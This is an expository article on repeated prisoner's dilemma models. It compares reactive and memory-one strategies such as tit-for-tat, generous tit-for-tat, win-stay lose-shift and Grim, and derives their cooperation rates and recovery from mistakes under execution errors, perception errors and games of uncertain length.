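# Memory-one and reactive strategies in repeated games with execution errors and uncertain length

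## The repeated game and the two kinds of strategy

Direct reciprocity is cooperation between individuals who meet repeatedly and base their behavior on what the other did before. Biologists and economists study it with repeated games, especially the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Much of the theory concerns players who remember only the previous round. Reactive strategies depend only on the partner's last move, while memory-one strategies can also depend on the player's own. Researchers have reached different answers about whether remembering one's own move helps when moves sometimes go wrong and the game may end soon. Their answers have varied with the error rate, the length of the game and, quite often, how they defined doing better.

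### The donation game

The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Player defects | b | 0 |

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting saves the cost of 1 whatever the partner does, so in a single round two players who care only about payoff both defect and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Natural selection favors defection even if the players don't reason about payoffs. When members of a population meet at random for one round, defectors earn more than cooperators, so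 their share grows.

In the 1950s, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues at the RAND Corporation play a game of this sort, and the colleagues seemed to become more cooperative over the rounds. John Nash objected that they had been playing a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak recount in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*. In the repeated game, a player can reward cooperation with later cooperation and punish defection with later defection.

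A tit-for-tat (TFT) player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. With the payoffs above, two TFT players each get 2 per round. If one of them switches to always defecting (ALLD), that player gets 3 in the first round and 0 in each later round, because the TFT partner stops cooperating. Over ten rounds, the player would total 3 by switching and 20 by staying with TFT. If the game nearly always ends after the first round, switching gives the higher expected total.

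The players must not know which round is the last. García and van Veelen (2018) give the standard argument in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Both players defect in a known final round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then defect in the round before it too, since their choices there cannot affect the final round, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Models therefore let the game end at random. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. ALLD remains a best reply to ALLD however long the game, since cooperating with an unconditional defector lowers a player's payoff and brings nothing in return.

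### Reactive and memory-one strategies

Players with no memory cannot reciprocate. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) restricted a simulated population to unconditional strategies, and evolution led to defection. A reciprocator needs to know at least the partner's last move, and a reactive strategy uses only that. It consists of the probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after the partner defected. Some authors call such a strategy "reactive-one", or "memory-1/2" because the player takes into account only half of the last round.

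A memory-one strategy depends on both players' moves in the last round, so it has four cooperation probabilities, (pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD). The first letter is the player's own move and the second is the partner's. For example, pCD is the probability that the player cooperates after a round in which the player cooperated and the partner defected.

Every reactive strategy is also a memory-one strategy. A reactive player cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and with probability q after the partner defects, whatever their own last move was. So pCC = pDC = p and pCD = pDD = q, and the pair (p, q) becomes (p, q, p, q) in memory-one form. A memory-one strategy is not reactive if its response depends on the player's own last move. Unlike a reactive player, a memory-one player can respond differently to being exploited (CD) than to mutual defection (DD), and differently to mutual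 cooperation (CC) than to having exploited a cooperator (DC).

Six strategies recur throughout the literature.

| Strategy | Vector | Reactive? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | yes | cooperate regardless |
| Always defect (ALLD) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | yes | defect regardless |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | yes | copy the partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | (1, g, 1, g) | yes | return cooperation, forgive a defection with probability g |
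| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | no | cooperate only after mutual cooperation |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | no | cooperate only if both made the same move |

The name win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) describes the same vector in terms of payoffs. In the donation game, a player does well when the partner cooperates, earning b − c or b, and badly when the partner defects, earning −c or 0. A WSLS player repeats the last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. After mutual defection, the player therefore switches to cooperation, which gives the vector its final 1. Grim differs from WSLS only in that entry.

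Baek and colleagues set the generosity g of GTFT at 1 − c/b, which is two thirds when b = 3 and c = 1. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses the name GTFT for any g above zero. The difference matters when interpreting reports that GTFT did well or badly.

All the strategies in the table except GTFT are deterministic, meaning each entry is 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 = 4 deterministic reactive strategies: ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat (0, 1, 0, 1), which cooperates only after the opponent defects. Of the 2⁴ = 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, four are these reactive ones, and the other twelve, including Grim and WSLS, depend on the player's own previous move. Stochastic strategies may use any probability between 0 and 1, so both sets become infinite. The reactive strategies then form a two-dimensional subset of the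 four-dimensional cube of memory-one strategies, so four probabilities drawn at random will almost never give a reactive strategy.

These counts leave out the first move, which has no previous round to respond to. A full description also needs the probability of cooperating in round one. Its influence dies away in an endless game with occasional mistakes, but in a short game it can matter more than all the others.

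### Mistakes and game length

The execution error ε is the probability that a player does the opposite of what the strategy prescribes. A player who intends to cooperate with probability p actually cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.01, TFT in practice is (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01). At ε = 0.5, players cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever their strategy. Both players see the actual move, and any later response depends on it rather than on the intended move. For example, a WSLS player who defects by accident treats the round as one in which they defected.

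The continuation probability δ is the probability that another round follows the current one. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). This gives two rounds for δ = 0.5, ten for δ = 0.9 and a hundred for δ = 0.99, while δ = 1 means an infinite game. Game lengths vary widely around these averages. With δ = 0.9, one game in ten stops after the first round and about one in eight goes past the twentieth.

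The expected number of mistakes in a game depends on both δ and ε. At δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, a pair makes twenty moves on average, one of them a mistake. At δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, errors are five times rarer, but the pair makes two hundred moves on average and about two mistakes. A strategy therefore still has to deal with errors in a long game, even if they are rare. Only about one two-round game in twenty-five contains a mistake at ε = 0.01, so a strategy's ability to recover from mistakes is rarely used.

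Many studies fix one of the two parameters. Baek and colleagues set δ = 1 throughout, as did Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, so the findings of both studies apply only indirectly to short games. Sun, Su and Wang (2025) varied both parameters in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*.

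### From tit-for-tat to win-stay, lose-shift

TFT became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played every program against every other. The first tournament drew 14 entries. The winner was TFT, the shortest program, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport. TFT also won the second tournament, which had more than sixty entries.

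The second tournament's rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which puts δ at about 0.9965 and the expected length near 289 rounds. But Axelrod drew five lengths in advance, averaging 151, and used them for every pair. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code working again and reran the event 25,000 times. TFT won about 63% of the reruns, so its victory was likely but not certain with that field of entrants. A more elaborate relative of TFT by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol), reanalysed data from the first tournament and concluded that TFT's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoff values and the criterion of success.

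The tournaments also did not expose TFT's main weakness, because the programs never made execution errors. When moves can fail, one accidental defection between two TFT players starts a run of retaliation that neither can stop. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated evolving populations of reactive players. TFT replaced defectors, and GTFT then replaced TFT. A good value of g is large enough to end retaliation quickly but small enough that defectors gain nothing from the forgiveness.

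A year later, Nowak and Sigmund let players use their own last move as well, and a different strategy won. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), they called it Pavlov; it is WSLS. They credited it with two advantages over TFT, that it corrects occasional mistakes and that it exploits unconditional cooperators (ALLC). The second advantage protects cooperation. In a population of TFT players, ALLC players can spread unnoticed, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them. A WSLS player who defects by mistake against an ALLC partner keeps defecting, which prevents ALLC from spreading.

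WSLS is a memory-one strategy with no reactive equivalent. Sun and colleagues found that reactive strategies coped better with frequent errors in their evolving populations. They dispute the conclusion many readers drew from the success of WSLS, that remembering one's own move helps precisely when there is noise.

### What counts as winning

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "winning", which has at least three meanings in this literature. One is earning more than the co-player in a direct encounter. ALLD never earns less than its co-player. TFT without errors never earns more, so it won Axelrod's tournaments without winning a single match, by averaging well over many co-players. Hilbe and colleagues call strategies that can never earn less than their co-player "rivals", and contrast them with "partners", which aim at the payoff of mutual cooperation and punish co-players who refuse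 it. In a game of finite expected length, no strategy can be both a rival and a partner.

Resisting defectors is a different test, which compares what an ALLD player earns in a population of, say, TFT players with what the TFT players earn from each other. The defector slightly outscores each TFT player it meets, but TFT passes because the defector still earns less than they do. ALLC fails because a defector among ALLC players earns more than they earn from each other.

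A strategy may also help raise cooperation in an evolving population, where players copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. The measure is the share of cooperative moves over a very long time, which describes the whole strategy set more than any single strategy. A milder strategy that ALLD can beat may still replace one that resists ALLD, as ALLC can replace TFT.

Reactive and memory-one strategies are harder to compare in this last sense. The memory-one set contains every reactive strategy, since a player can always ignore their own last move. Its best member is therefore never worse than the best reactive strategy, whatever the error rate, game length or measure. But this does not guarantee that a population with access to memory-one strategies will cooperate at least as much as one without.

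Baek and colleagues found that memory-one strategies generally led to more cooperation in infinite games with few errors. But Sun and colleagues found that reactive strategies have the advantage when errors are frequent or games are short. Schmid and colleagues let two learners with different strategy sets adapt to each other, and the reactive learner earned more than the memory-one learner under a wide range of conditions. The best memory-one strategy is at least as good as the best reactive one, because the memory-one set includes every reactive strategy. But evolution and learning do not go straight to the best member of a set, and the larger set also has many more bad strategies they can reach.

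## How the payoffs of two strategies are calculated

The usual way to calculate what one reactive or memory-one strategy earns against another is to follow the two players from round to round, work out how often each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD occurs, and weight the payoffs by those frequencies. The first letter of each outcome is player 1's move and the second is player 2's.

### Errors and the transition matrix

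The first step is to include errors in each strategy's cooperation probabilities. If a player intends to cooperate with probability p and errors occur at rate ε, the actual probability is (1 − 2ε)p + ε, so errors move every probability toward one half. A player who makes errors behaves exactly like an error-free player with these adjusted probabilities, so the rest of the calculation can ignore errors. Nowak and Sigmund (1988), in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, pointed out that a p of 0.95 can describe a player who randomizes, or one who always intends to cooperate and fails one time in twenty.

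The adjusted strategies define a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states here are the four outcomes of a round, and the chain has this property because memory-one players respond only to the last outcome. Let pCC, pCD, pDC and pDD be player 1's adjusted probabilities, and sCC, sCD, sDC and sDD player 2's. The players choose independently, so the probability of each pair of moves is the product of the moves' individual probabilities. These products form the transition matrix M, whose rows correspond to the last outcome and columns to the next.

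| | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After CC | pCC·sCC | pCC(1 − sCC) | (1 − pCC)sCC | (1 − pCC)(1 − sCC) |
| After CD | pCD·sDC | pCD(1 − sDC) | (1 − pCD)sDC | (1 − pCD)(1 − sDC) |
| After DC | pDC·sCD | pDC(1 − sCD) | (1 − pDC)sCD | (1 − pDC)(1 − sCD) |
| After DD | pDD·sDD | pDD(1 − sDD) | (1 − pDD)sDD | (1 − pDD)(1 − sDD) |

Player 2's subscripts are swapped in the two middle rows. After CD, player 1 has cooperated and player 2 has defected. This is DC from player 2's side, so player 2 cooperates with probability sDC.

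### Averaging over the rounds

The first round has no previous outcome. If the players open with cooperation with probabilities y1 and y2, the first-round chances of the four outcomes are

v0 = (y1·y2, y1(1 − y2), (1 − y1)y2, (1 − y1)(1 − y2)).

Multiplying v0 by M gives the chances for the second round, multiplying by M again gives those for the third, and so on. Weighting each round by the chance that the game reaches it gives the expected number of rounds with each outcome, v0(I + δM + δ²M² + …), where I is the identity matrix. The series in brackets sums to (I − δM)^−1. Dividing by the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), then gives

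v = (1 − δ)v0(I − δM)^−1.

The entries of v add up to 1 and are the shares of the four outcomes among all rounds played. Longer games contribute more rounds, so they have more weight in these shares.

The formula cannot be used for the infinite game, where δ = 1, because I − M has no inverse. But it is equivalent to v = (1 − δ)v0 + δvM. At δ = 1 the first-round term disappears, leaving v = vM. A v that satisfies this equation is a stationary distribution, meaning that one more round does not change it. When players make errors, every entry of M is positive, and Baek and colleagues use this to show that only one stationary distribution exists. The pair's long-run behavior therefore does not depend on how they began. Without errors there can be several stationary distributions. Two deterministic players then end up repeating a cycle of outcomes, as Sun and colleagues note, and their first moves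 can decide which cycle.

Player 1's payoff per round is (b − c)vCC − c·vCD + b·vDC. Let x1 = vCC + vCD be the share of rounds in which player 1 cooperates, and x2 = vCC + vDC the share in which player 2 does. The payoff is then b·x2 − c·x1, because player 1 gains b whenever player 2 cooperates and loses c whenever player 1 does. In the donation game, it therefore doesn't matter whether the two players cooperate in the same rounds or in different ones. The proofs in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) also use this fact for players who remember several rounds. The timing does matter with Axelrod's payoffs, which are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. With these payoffs, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5, while two who alternate together between CC and DD average 2.

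### A shortcut for reactive players

Since only x1 and x2 matter, it would be convenient to skip the matrix and calculate them directly. For reactive players this is possible. Let r = p − q, with both probabilities already adjusted for errors. In any round after the first, player 1 cooperates with probability q1 + r1·z, where z is the probability that player 2 cooperated in the round before. Every round has the same chance δ of being followed by another, so the rounds with a successor are a fair sample of all rounds, and the average of z is just x2. Hence

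x1 = (1 − δ)y1 + δ(q1 + r1·x2)

x2 = (1 − δ)y2 + δ(q2 + r2·x1).

The first term in each line covers opening rounds, which make up a share 1 − δ of all rounds, and the second covers the rest. Substituting one line into the other gives

x1 = [(1 − δ)y1 + δq1 + δr1((1 − δ)y2 + δq2)] / (1 − δ²r1r2).

*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) solves the matrix formula for reactive players to obtain all four entries of v. Adding the two entries in which player 1 cooperates gives the same expression.

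When TFT plays ALLD with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the ALLD player cooperates only by mistake, in 1% of rounds. The TFT player cooperates at an average rate of 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 0.117, mostly because of its opening move. ALLD therefore earns about 0.34 per round, and TFT loses about 0.09.

In the infinite game, the solution simplifies to x1 = (q1 + r1q2)/(1 − r1r2). In *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023) credit this formula to Nowak and call r a player's responsiveness. Errors multiply r by 1 − 2ε, so a player who errs more often responds less strongly to the partner's moves.

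Memory-one players do not in general allow this shortcut, because x1 and x2 leave out how often the two players' moves coincide. Suppose two WSLS players each cooperated with probability one half in the last round. If their moves always matched, both will now cooperate, errors aside. If their moves always differed, both will defect. Two TFT players would cooperate with probability one half in either case. In general, player 1's probability of cooperating next is

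pDD + (pCD − pDD)x1 + (pDC − pDD)x2 + (pCC − pCD − pDC + pDD)vCC,

where x1, x2 and vCC are the probabilities for the round before. For a reactive strategy the coefficient of vCC is p − q − p + q = 0, and the coefficient of x1 is zero too. For WSLS without errors the coefficient of vCC is 2. The frequency of mutual cooperation then becomes a third unknown with an equation of its own, in which the two players' probabilities are multiplied together. A computer solves the three equations at once, but the general solution is too long to be of much use on paper.

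### Tit-for-tat against itself

Two TFT players have the same cooperation rate x, so the two lines of the shortcut become one. At ε = 0.01 the adjusted values are y = p = 0.99, q = 0.01 and r = 0.98, which gives

x = [0.99(1 − δ) + 0.01δ] / (1 − 0.98δ).

The cooperation rate is 0.108/0.118, or about 0.92, at δ = 0.9, about 0.66 at δ = 0.99, and 0.01/0.02, or exactly 0.5, in the infinite game. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player earns 1.83, 1.33 and 1 per round respectively, compared with 2 without errors. These figures assume that errors can also occur on the opening move. Sun and colleagues' formula applies errors only from the second round on, which raises the first two rates to 0.924 and 0.668.

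The transition matrix shows where the cooperation goes.

| | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After CC | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| After CD | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| After DC | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| After DD | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

The large entries form three loops: mutual cooperation repeats, mutual defection repeats, and CD and DC alternate. Without errors, the players stay in the loop where they start. Two TFT players start with mutual cooperation, so their cooperation rate is 1. With errors, they have about a 2% chance of leaving their current loop in any round, so they stay in it for about fifty rounds on average. Most ten-round games end before the first mistake, but a game of several hundred rounds usually passes through all three loops.

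Every column of the matrix adds up to 1, so if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Each outcome therefore has probability one quarter in the stationary distribution, and the cooperation rate is one half. A TFT player's probability of cooperating falls toward one half gradually. In round n it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^n, which is 0.99 in the first round, 0.91 in the tenth and 0.57 in the hundredth.

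### The order of the limits

Nothing in that argument depends on errors being as common as one in a hundred. For any error rate, the TFT pair's cooperation rate is

x = ½ + (½ − ε)(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + 2δε).

As errors become rare (ε → 0) and games become longer (δ → 1), x approaches 1 if the limit in ε is taken first, but one half if the limit in δ is taken first. In the infinite game, x is therefore exactly 0.5 even when the error rate is one in a million.

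| Error rate | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | Infinite game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 0.915 | 0.664 | 0.523 | 0.5 |
| ε = 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.917 | 0.666 | 0.5 |
| ε = 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.917 | 0.5 |
| ε = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Making errors rarer only delays the loss of cooperation. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, estimate that a pair needs on the order of 1/ε rounds to escape from a loop. An infinite game lasts longer than that for any ε above zero, so the opening move eventually makes no difference. A game of finite expected length may well end before the pair escapes.

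The table is nearly constant along its diagonals because games ten times as long with errors ten times as rare contain about the same number of mistakes. A pair makes m = 2ε/(1 − δ) mistakes per game on average, so an error rate of one in a thousand is low for a game of ten rounds but rather high for a game of ten thousand. When errors are rare and games are long, the formula is close to ½ + 1/(2 + 2m), which is 0.92 for m = 0.2 and 0.67 for m = 2.

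Error-free TFT has a responsiveness r of exactly 1, so the infinite-game formula gives 0/0, and only the opening moves determine the result. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, leave the opening move out of their infinite game because that move matters only in corner cases like this one, which any small error removes.

The same problem arises with deterministic memory-one strategies. El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013), in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games*, analyzed the infinite game for all 16 of them with very small error rates. One of their examples is Grim against (1, 0, 1, 1), a player who defects only after being exploited. If both open with cooperation and never err, they cooperate forever. With errors, however rare, mutual cooperation occurs in only about a fifth of the rounds. A mistake by either player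 ends it, at a rate of about 2ε per round. The pair then alternates between DC and DD, and returns to CC only if the Grim player cooperates by mistake right after mutual defection, at a rate of about ε/2. The first rate is four times the second whatever the value of ε, so the pair spends four times as long away from mutual cooperation as in it.

Studies of the infinite game therefore have to specify whether errors are absent or very rare. Baek and colleagues assume very rare errors, and call a strategy a self-cooperator if its cooperation rate against itself approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. TFT is not a self-cooperator because its rate stays at one half. Sun and colleagues cover both cases, and their measure of how much deterministic reactive strategies help cooperation changes abruptly for the same reason when even a tiny error rate is introduced.

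## How a pair recovers from a mistake

Two TFT players in an endless game cooperate only half the time, because neither ever undoes a mistake. Suppose that two players with the same strategy have been cooperating and that player 1 defects by accident in round 1. The table shows what happens next under different strategies if nobody makes another mistake. GTFT players forgive at random, so their row shows only one possible outcome.

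| Both players use | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Grim | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| GTFT | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC |
| WSLS | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |

### Four responses to one defection

In the TFT pair, player 2 retaliates in round 2 for player 1's mistaken defection in round 1. Player 1 cooperates in round 2 because player 2 cooperated in round 1. The two then take turns defecting until a second mistake, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation.

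Grim players cooperate only after mutual cooperation. After player 1's mistake in round 1, both keep defecting until they both cooperate by mistake in the same round. This has probability ε² per round, or once in 10,000 rounds at ε = 0.01. Baek and colleagues call Grim a self-defector because its cooperation rate against itself goes to 0 as errors become rare.

After a mistake, two GTFT players alternate defections as two TFT players do, except that whoever is due to retaliate forgives with probability g and cooperates instead. Forgiving once restores mutual cooperation, because the other player is already cooperating in that round. With g = 1/3, the pair defects three times on average, counting the mistake itself, but more than five times in about one case in eight.

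In the WSLS pair, player 1 earned b in round 1, a good result, and so defects again. Player 2 earned −c and switches to defection. Both get 0 in round 2, so both switch back to cooperation in round 3. The repair always takes one round of joint defection, so the pair defects three times in all, including the original mistake.

A reactive player cannot follow the WSLS path. Player 2 sees a defection in both round 1 and round 2, and has to answer the first by defecting and the second by cooperating. The two rounds differ only in player 2's own move, which a reactive strategy ignores. Player 1 likewise has to defect after DC but cooperate after CC. The recovery depends on player 1's second defection. If player 1 cooperated in round 2, as under the strategy (1, 0, 1, 1), player 2 would be retaliating in that same round, and the pair would alternate as two TFT players do.

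Remembering one's own move does not guarantee a repair, as Grim shows, but a pair can also use that memory to recover without joint defection. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, studied contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden had proposed in 1986. Each player has a standing, good or bad, and loses good standing by defecting without provocation. A contrite player who defects by mistake cooperates in the next round and accepts one retaliation, which does not change the retaliator's standing. The sequence is DC, CD, CC, with two defections instead of the three in a repair through joint defection. Contrite tit-for-tat is neither memory-one nor reactive, because no fixed number of past moves is always enough to work out who is in good standing.

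### Cooperation rates when mistakes keep coming

In an infinite game with errors, mistakes recur, sometimes while a pair is still recovering from an earlier one. The self-cooperation rate accounts for all of these mistakes. A player who errs at rate ε cooperates with probability at most 1 − ε, so the self-cooperation rate cannot exceed 1 − ε, which is the rate of an ALLC pair.

For GTFT, the reactive shortcut gives x = q + r·x, where q = (1 − 2ε)g + ε and r = (1 − 2ε)(1 − g). Solving for x gives

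x = 1 − ε / (1 − (1 − 2ε)(1 − g)).

The WSLS rate also has a simple derivation, even though the shortcut fails for memory-one strategies in general. WSLS players cooperate if the last two moves matched and defect if they differed. Both look at the same two moves, so they always intend the same thing. Their actual moves differ only if exactly one of them errs, which has probability m = 2ε(1 − ε) in every round, whatever happened before. After matching moves, which occur in a share 1 − m of rounds, both players succeed in cooperating with probability (1 − ε)². After differing moves, mutual cooperation takes two simultaneous errors and has probability ε². Rounds with one cooperator contribute half their share, m/2. Hence

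x = (1 − m)(1 − ε)² + mε² + m/2,

which simplifies to ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)³. The same kind of reasoning gives 3ε/2 − ε² for Grim.

| Error rate | ALLC | GTFT, g = 2/3 | GTFT, g = 1/3 | WSLS | TFT | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.864 | 0.786 | 0.756 | 0.5 | 0.140 |
| ε = 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.608 | 0.5 | 0.260 |

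WSLS and GTFT with g = 1/3 are practically tied at ε = 0.01 because both pairs average three defections per mistake. When mistakes are rare enough not to overlap, each pair defects in about 3ε of its moves. More generous GTFT pairs lose less, averaging 1.5 defections per mistake at g = 2/3.

Setting the two formulas equal shows that a GTFT pair cooperates more than a WSLS pair whenever g exceeds s²/(1 + s + s²), where s = 1 − 2ε. This threshold falls as errors become more common, from 0.33 at ε = 0.01 to 0.26 at ε = 0.1 and 0.18 at ε = 0.2. The usual upper limit on g is 1 − c/b, which falls from 2/3 at b = 3c to 1/3 at b = 1.5c.

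### When a second error interrupts the repair

WSLS performs worse as errors become frequent because, to recover, both players must defect in the same round and then both cooperate in the next. If only one player slips, whether toward defection or cooperation, their moves differ and both intend to defect in the next round, which delays mutual cooperation by a round. At ε = 0.2, this happens in 32% of rounds.

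GTFT players need no such coordination. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by accident, the pair returns to CC, just as if that player had forgiven the defection. At ε = 0.2, errors raise the chance of cooperating after a defection from 1/3 to 0.4, but they also lower the chance of returning cooperation from 1 to 0.8, so the pair still does worse overall.

Baek and colleagues observed that populations with stochastic strategies often settle on imperfect versions of WSLS, of the form (1, 0, 0, x) with x below 1, and that pairs using these strategies can take many rounds to recover. After mutual defection, each player cooperates with probability x, but the pair returns to mutual cooperation only if both cooperate in the same round. If only one does, both defect in the next round. Without further errors, the expected wait from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is (1 + 2x(1 − x))/x²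 rounds, which is 1 round for x = 1, 6 for x = 0.5 and 118 for x = 0.1. A GTFT pair with g = 0.1 takes 10 rounds on average to recover after the mistake, because a single player can end the retaliation.

Some rules are designed to prolong joint defection because a longer punishment makes exploitation less attractive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, studied one such rule, CORE. A CORE player keeps a running count of rounds in which the two moves matched and cooperates only when the count is at a threshold. Differing moves at the threshold reset the count to zero, while differing moves below it lower the count by one. With a threshold of 1, CORE is WSLS except that it opens with defection. With a threshold of 3, one mistake leads to three rounds of joint defection, or seven defections in all, so the pair's cooperation rate falls by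 about 7ε when errors are rare. Zhang and colleagues found that the self-cooperation rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. They also compared CORE with an all-or-none rule, under which players cooperate only if the moves matched in every one of the last k rounds. CORE pairs cooperated more, and the gap widened as both rules became stricter. Under the all-or-none rule, another mistake during recovery makes the players start the whole count again.

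### Misreading the partner's move

A perception error, in which a player misreads a move, leaves the players with different records of the round, unlike the execution errors considered so far.

Boerlijst and colleagues traced what happens after a single misreading. Suppose two WSLS players cooperate, but player 1 mistakes player 2's cooperation for defection. Player 1 believes the moves differed and defects in the next round. Both players see DC, so both defect in the following round and then return to cooperation. After the misreading, the path is the same as after an execution error. Contrite tit-for-tat quickly recovers from an execution error but fails here. Player 1 thinks its next defection is justified, while player 2 sees it as unprovoked and retaliates, which player 1 also regards as unprovoked. The players then take turns defecting, and their average payoff is 1 per round instead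 of 2 when b = 3 and c = 1. WSLS players avoid this because they keep no record of blame and respond only to the latest round, which both usually see correctly.

The long-run rates follow from a formula by El Seidy and colleagues that converts a strategy's four probabilities into those of a player who misreads moves. For TFT, misreading the partner at rate ε gives the same probabilities as execution errors at rate ε. The same is true of WSLS if players always remember their own move correctly, since misreading the partner always reverses the player's choice. GTFT players do better with perception errors than with execution errors. A player who misreads cooperation as defection still cooperates with probability g, so only a share 1 − g of these misreadings leads to defection. The pair therefore loses only 1 − g times as much cooperation as it would with execution errors.

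WSLS players can also misremember their own last move, which doesn't affect reactive players. If two WSLS players misremember their own and the other's last move, each with probability ε, they cooperate with each other at a rate of ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)⁶.

| Error rate | GTFT, g = 1/3: execution errors | GTFT, g = 1/3: misreading the partner | WSLS: execution errors, or misreading the partner | WSLS: misreading both moves |
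|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.943 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.786 | 0.857 | 0.756 | 0.631 |
| ε = 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.608 | 0.523 |

The last column is a pessimistic case, because people usually remember their own moves better than they read other people's, an assumption El Seidy and colleagues also make. Even so, the numbers show a disadvantage of the larger memory, because WSLS players rely on two pieces of information and an error in either one makes them choose the wrong move.

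Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, combined all three kinds of error. A WSLS player makes the wrong move when an odd number of errors occurs, since two errors cancel out. With each kind at 1%, this happens in about 2.9% of moves, and the self-cooperation rate drops to 0.917. Ioannou also had WSLS compete with ALLD and ALLC under Axelrod's payoffs, with the three error rates equal, and found that ALLD was the best choice against every opponent at low error rates. The set did not include TFT or GTFT, so the comparison doesn't show how reactive reciprocators would have fared. Ioannou's *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (2013) used a genetic algorithm to evolve more elaborate strategies under both execution and perception errors. As errors became more likely, the evolved strategies became simpler, cooperated less with each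 other and tolerated defection less.

### When the game may end first

In a game of finite expected length, restoring cooperation after a mistake benefits the players only if enough rounds remain. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that the result of such a game depends on when the errors happen. A mistake in the last round causes one defection whatever the strategy, while a mistake in the first round leaves time for all the retaliation it provokes.

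If errors are rare enough that a second one does not interfere, a mistake in a WSLS pair leads to an average of 1 + 2δ defections, counting the mistake itself and two more if there is another round. In a TFT pair, there is one defection in every round from the mistake onward, or 1/(1 − δ) on average. The averages are 1/(1 − δ(1 − g)) for GTFT and (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) for Grim.

| Defections per mistake | δ = 0.5 (2 rounds) | δ = 0.9 (10 rounds) | δ = 0.99 (100 rounds) |
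|---|---|---|---|
| GTFT, g = 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.94 |
| WSLS | 2 | 2.8 | 2.98 |
| TFT | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Grim | 3 | 19 | 199 |

When a game lasts two rounds on average, a WSLS pair loses as much from its joint defection after a mistake as a TFT pair loses from alternating defections. This is because the game reaches the round in which WSLS players resume cooperation only a quarter of the time. In shorter games the TFT pair loses less. At ten expected rounds WSLS already has a large advantage over TFT, and at a hundred the advantage is far larger. GTFT with g = 1/3 does slightly better than WSLS at every finite length, because its players do not have to defect together before they can cooperate again.

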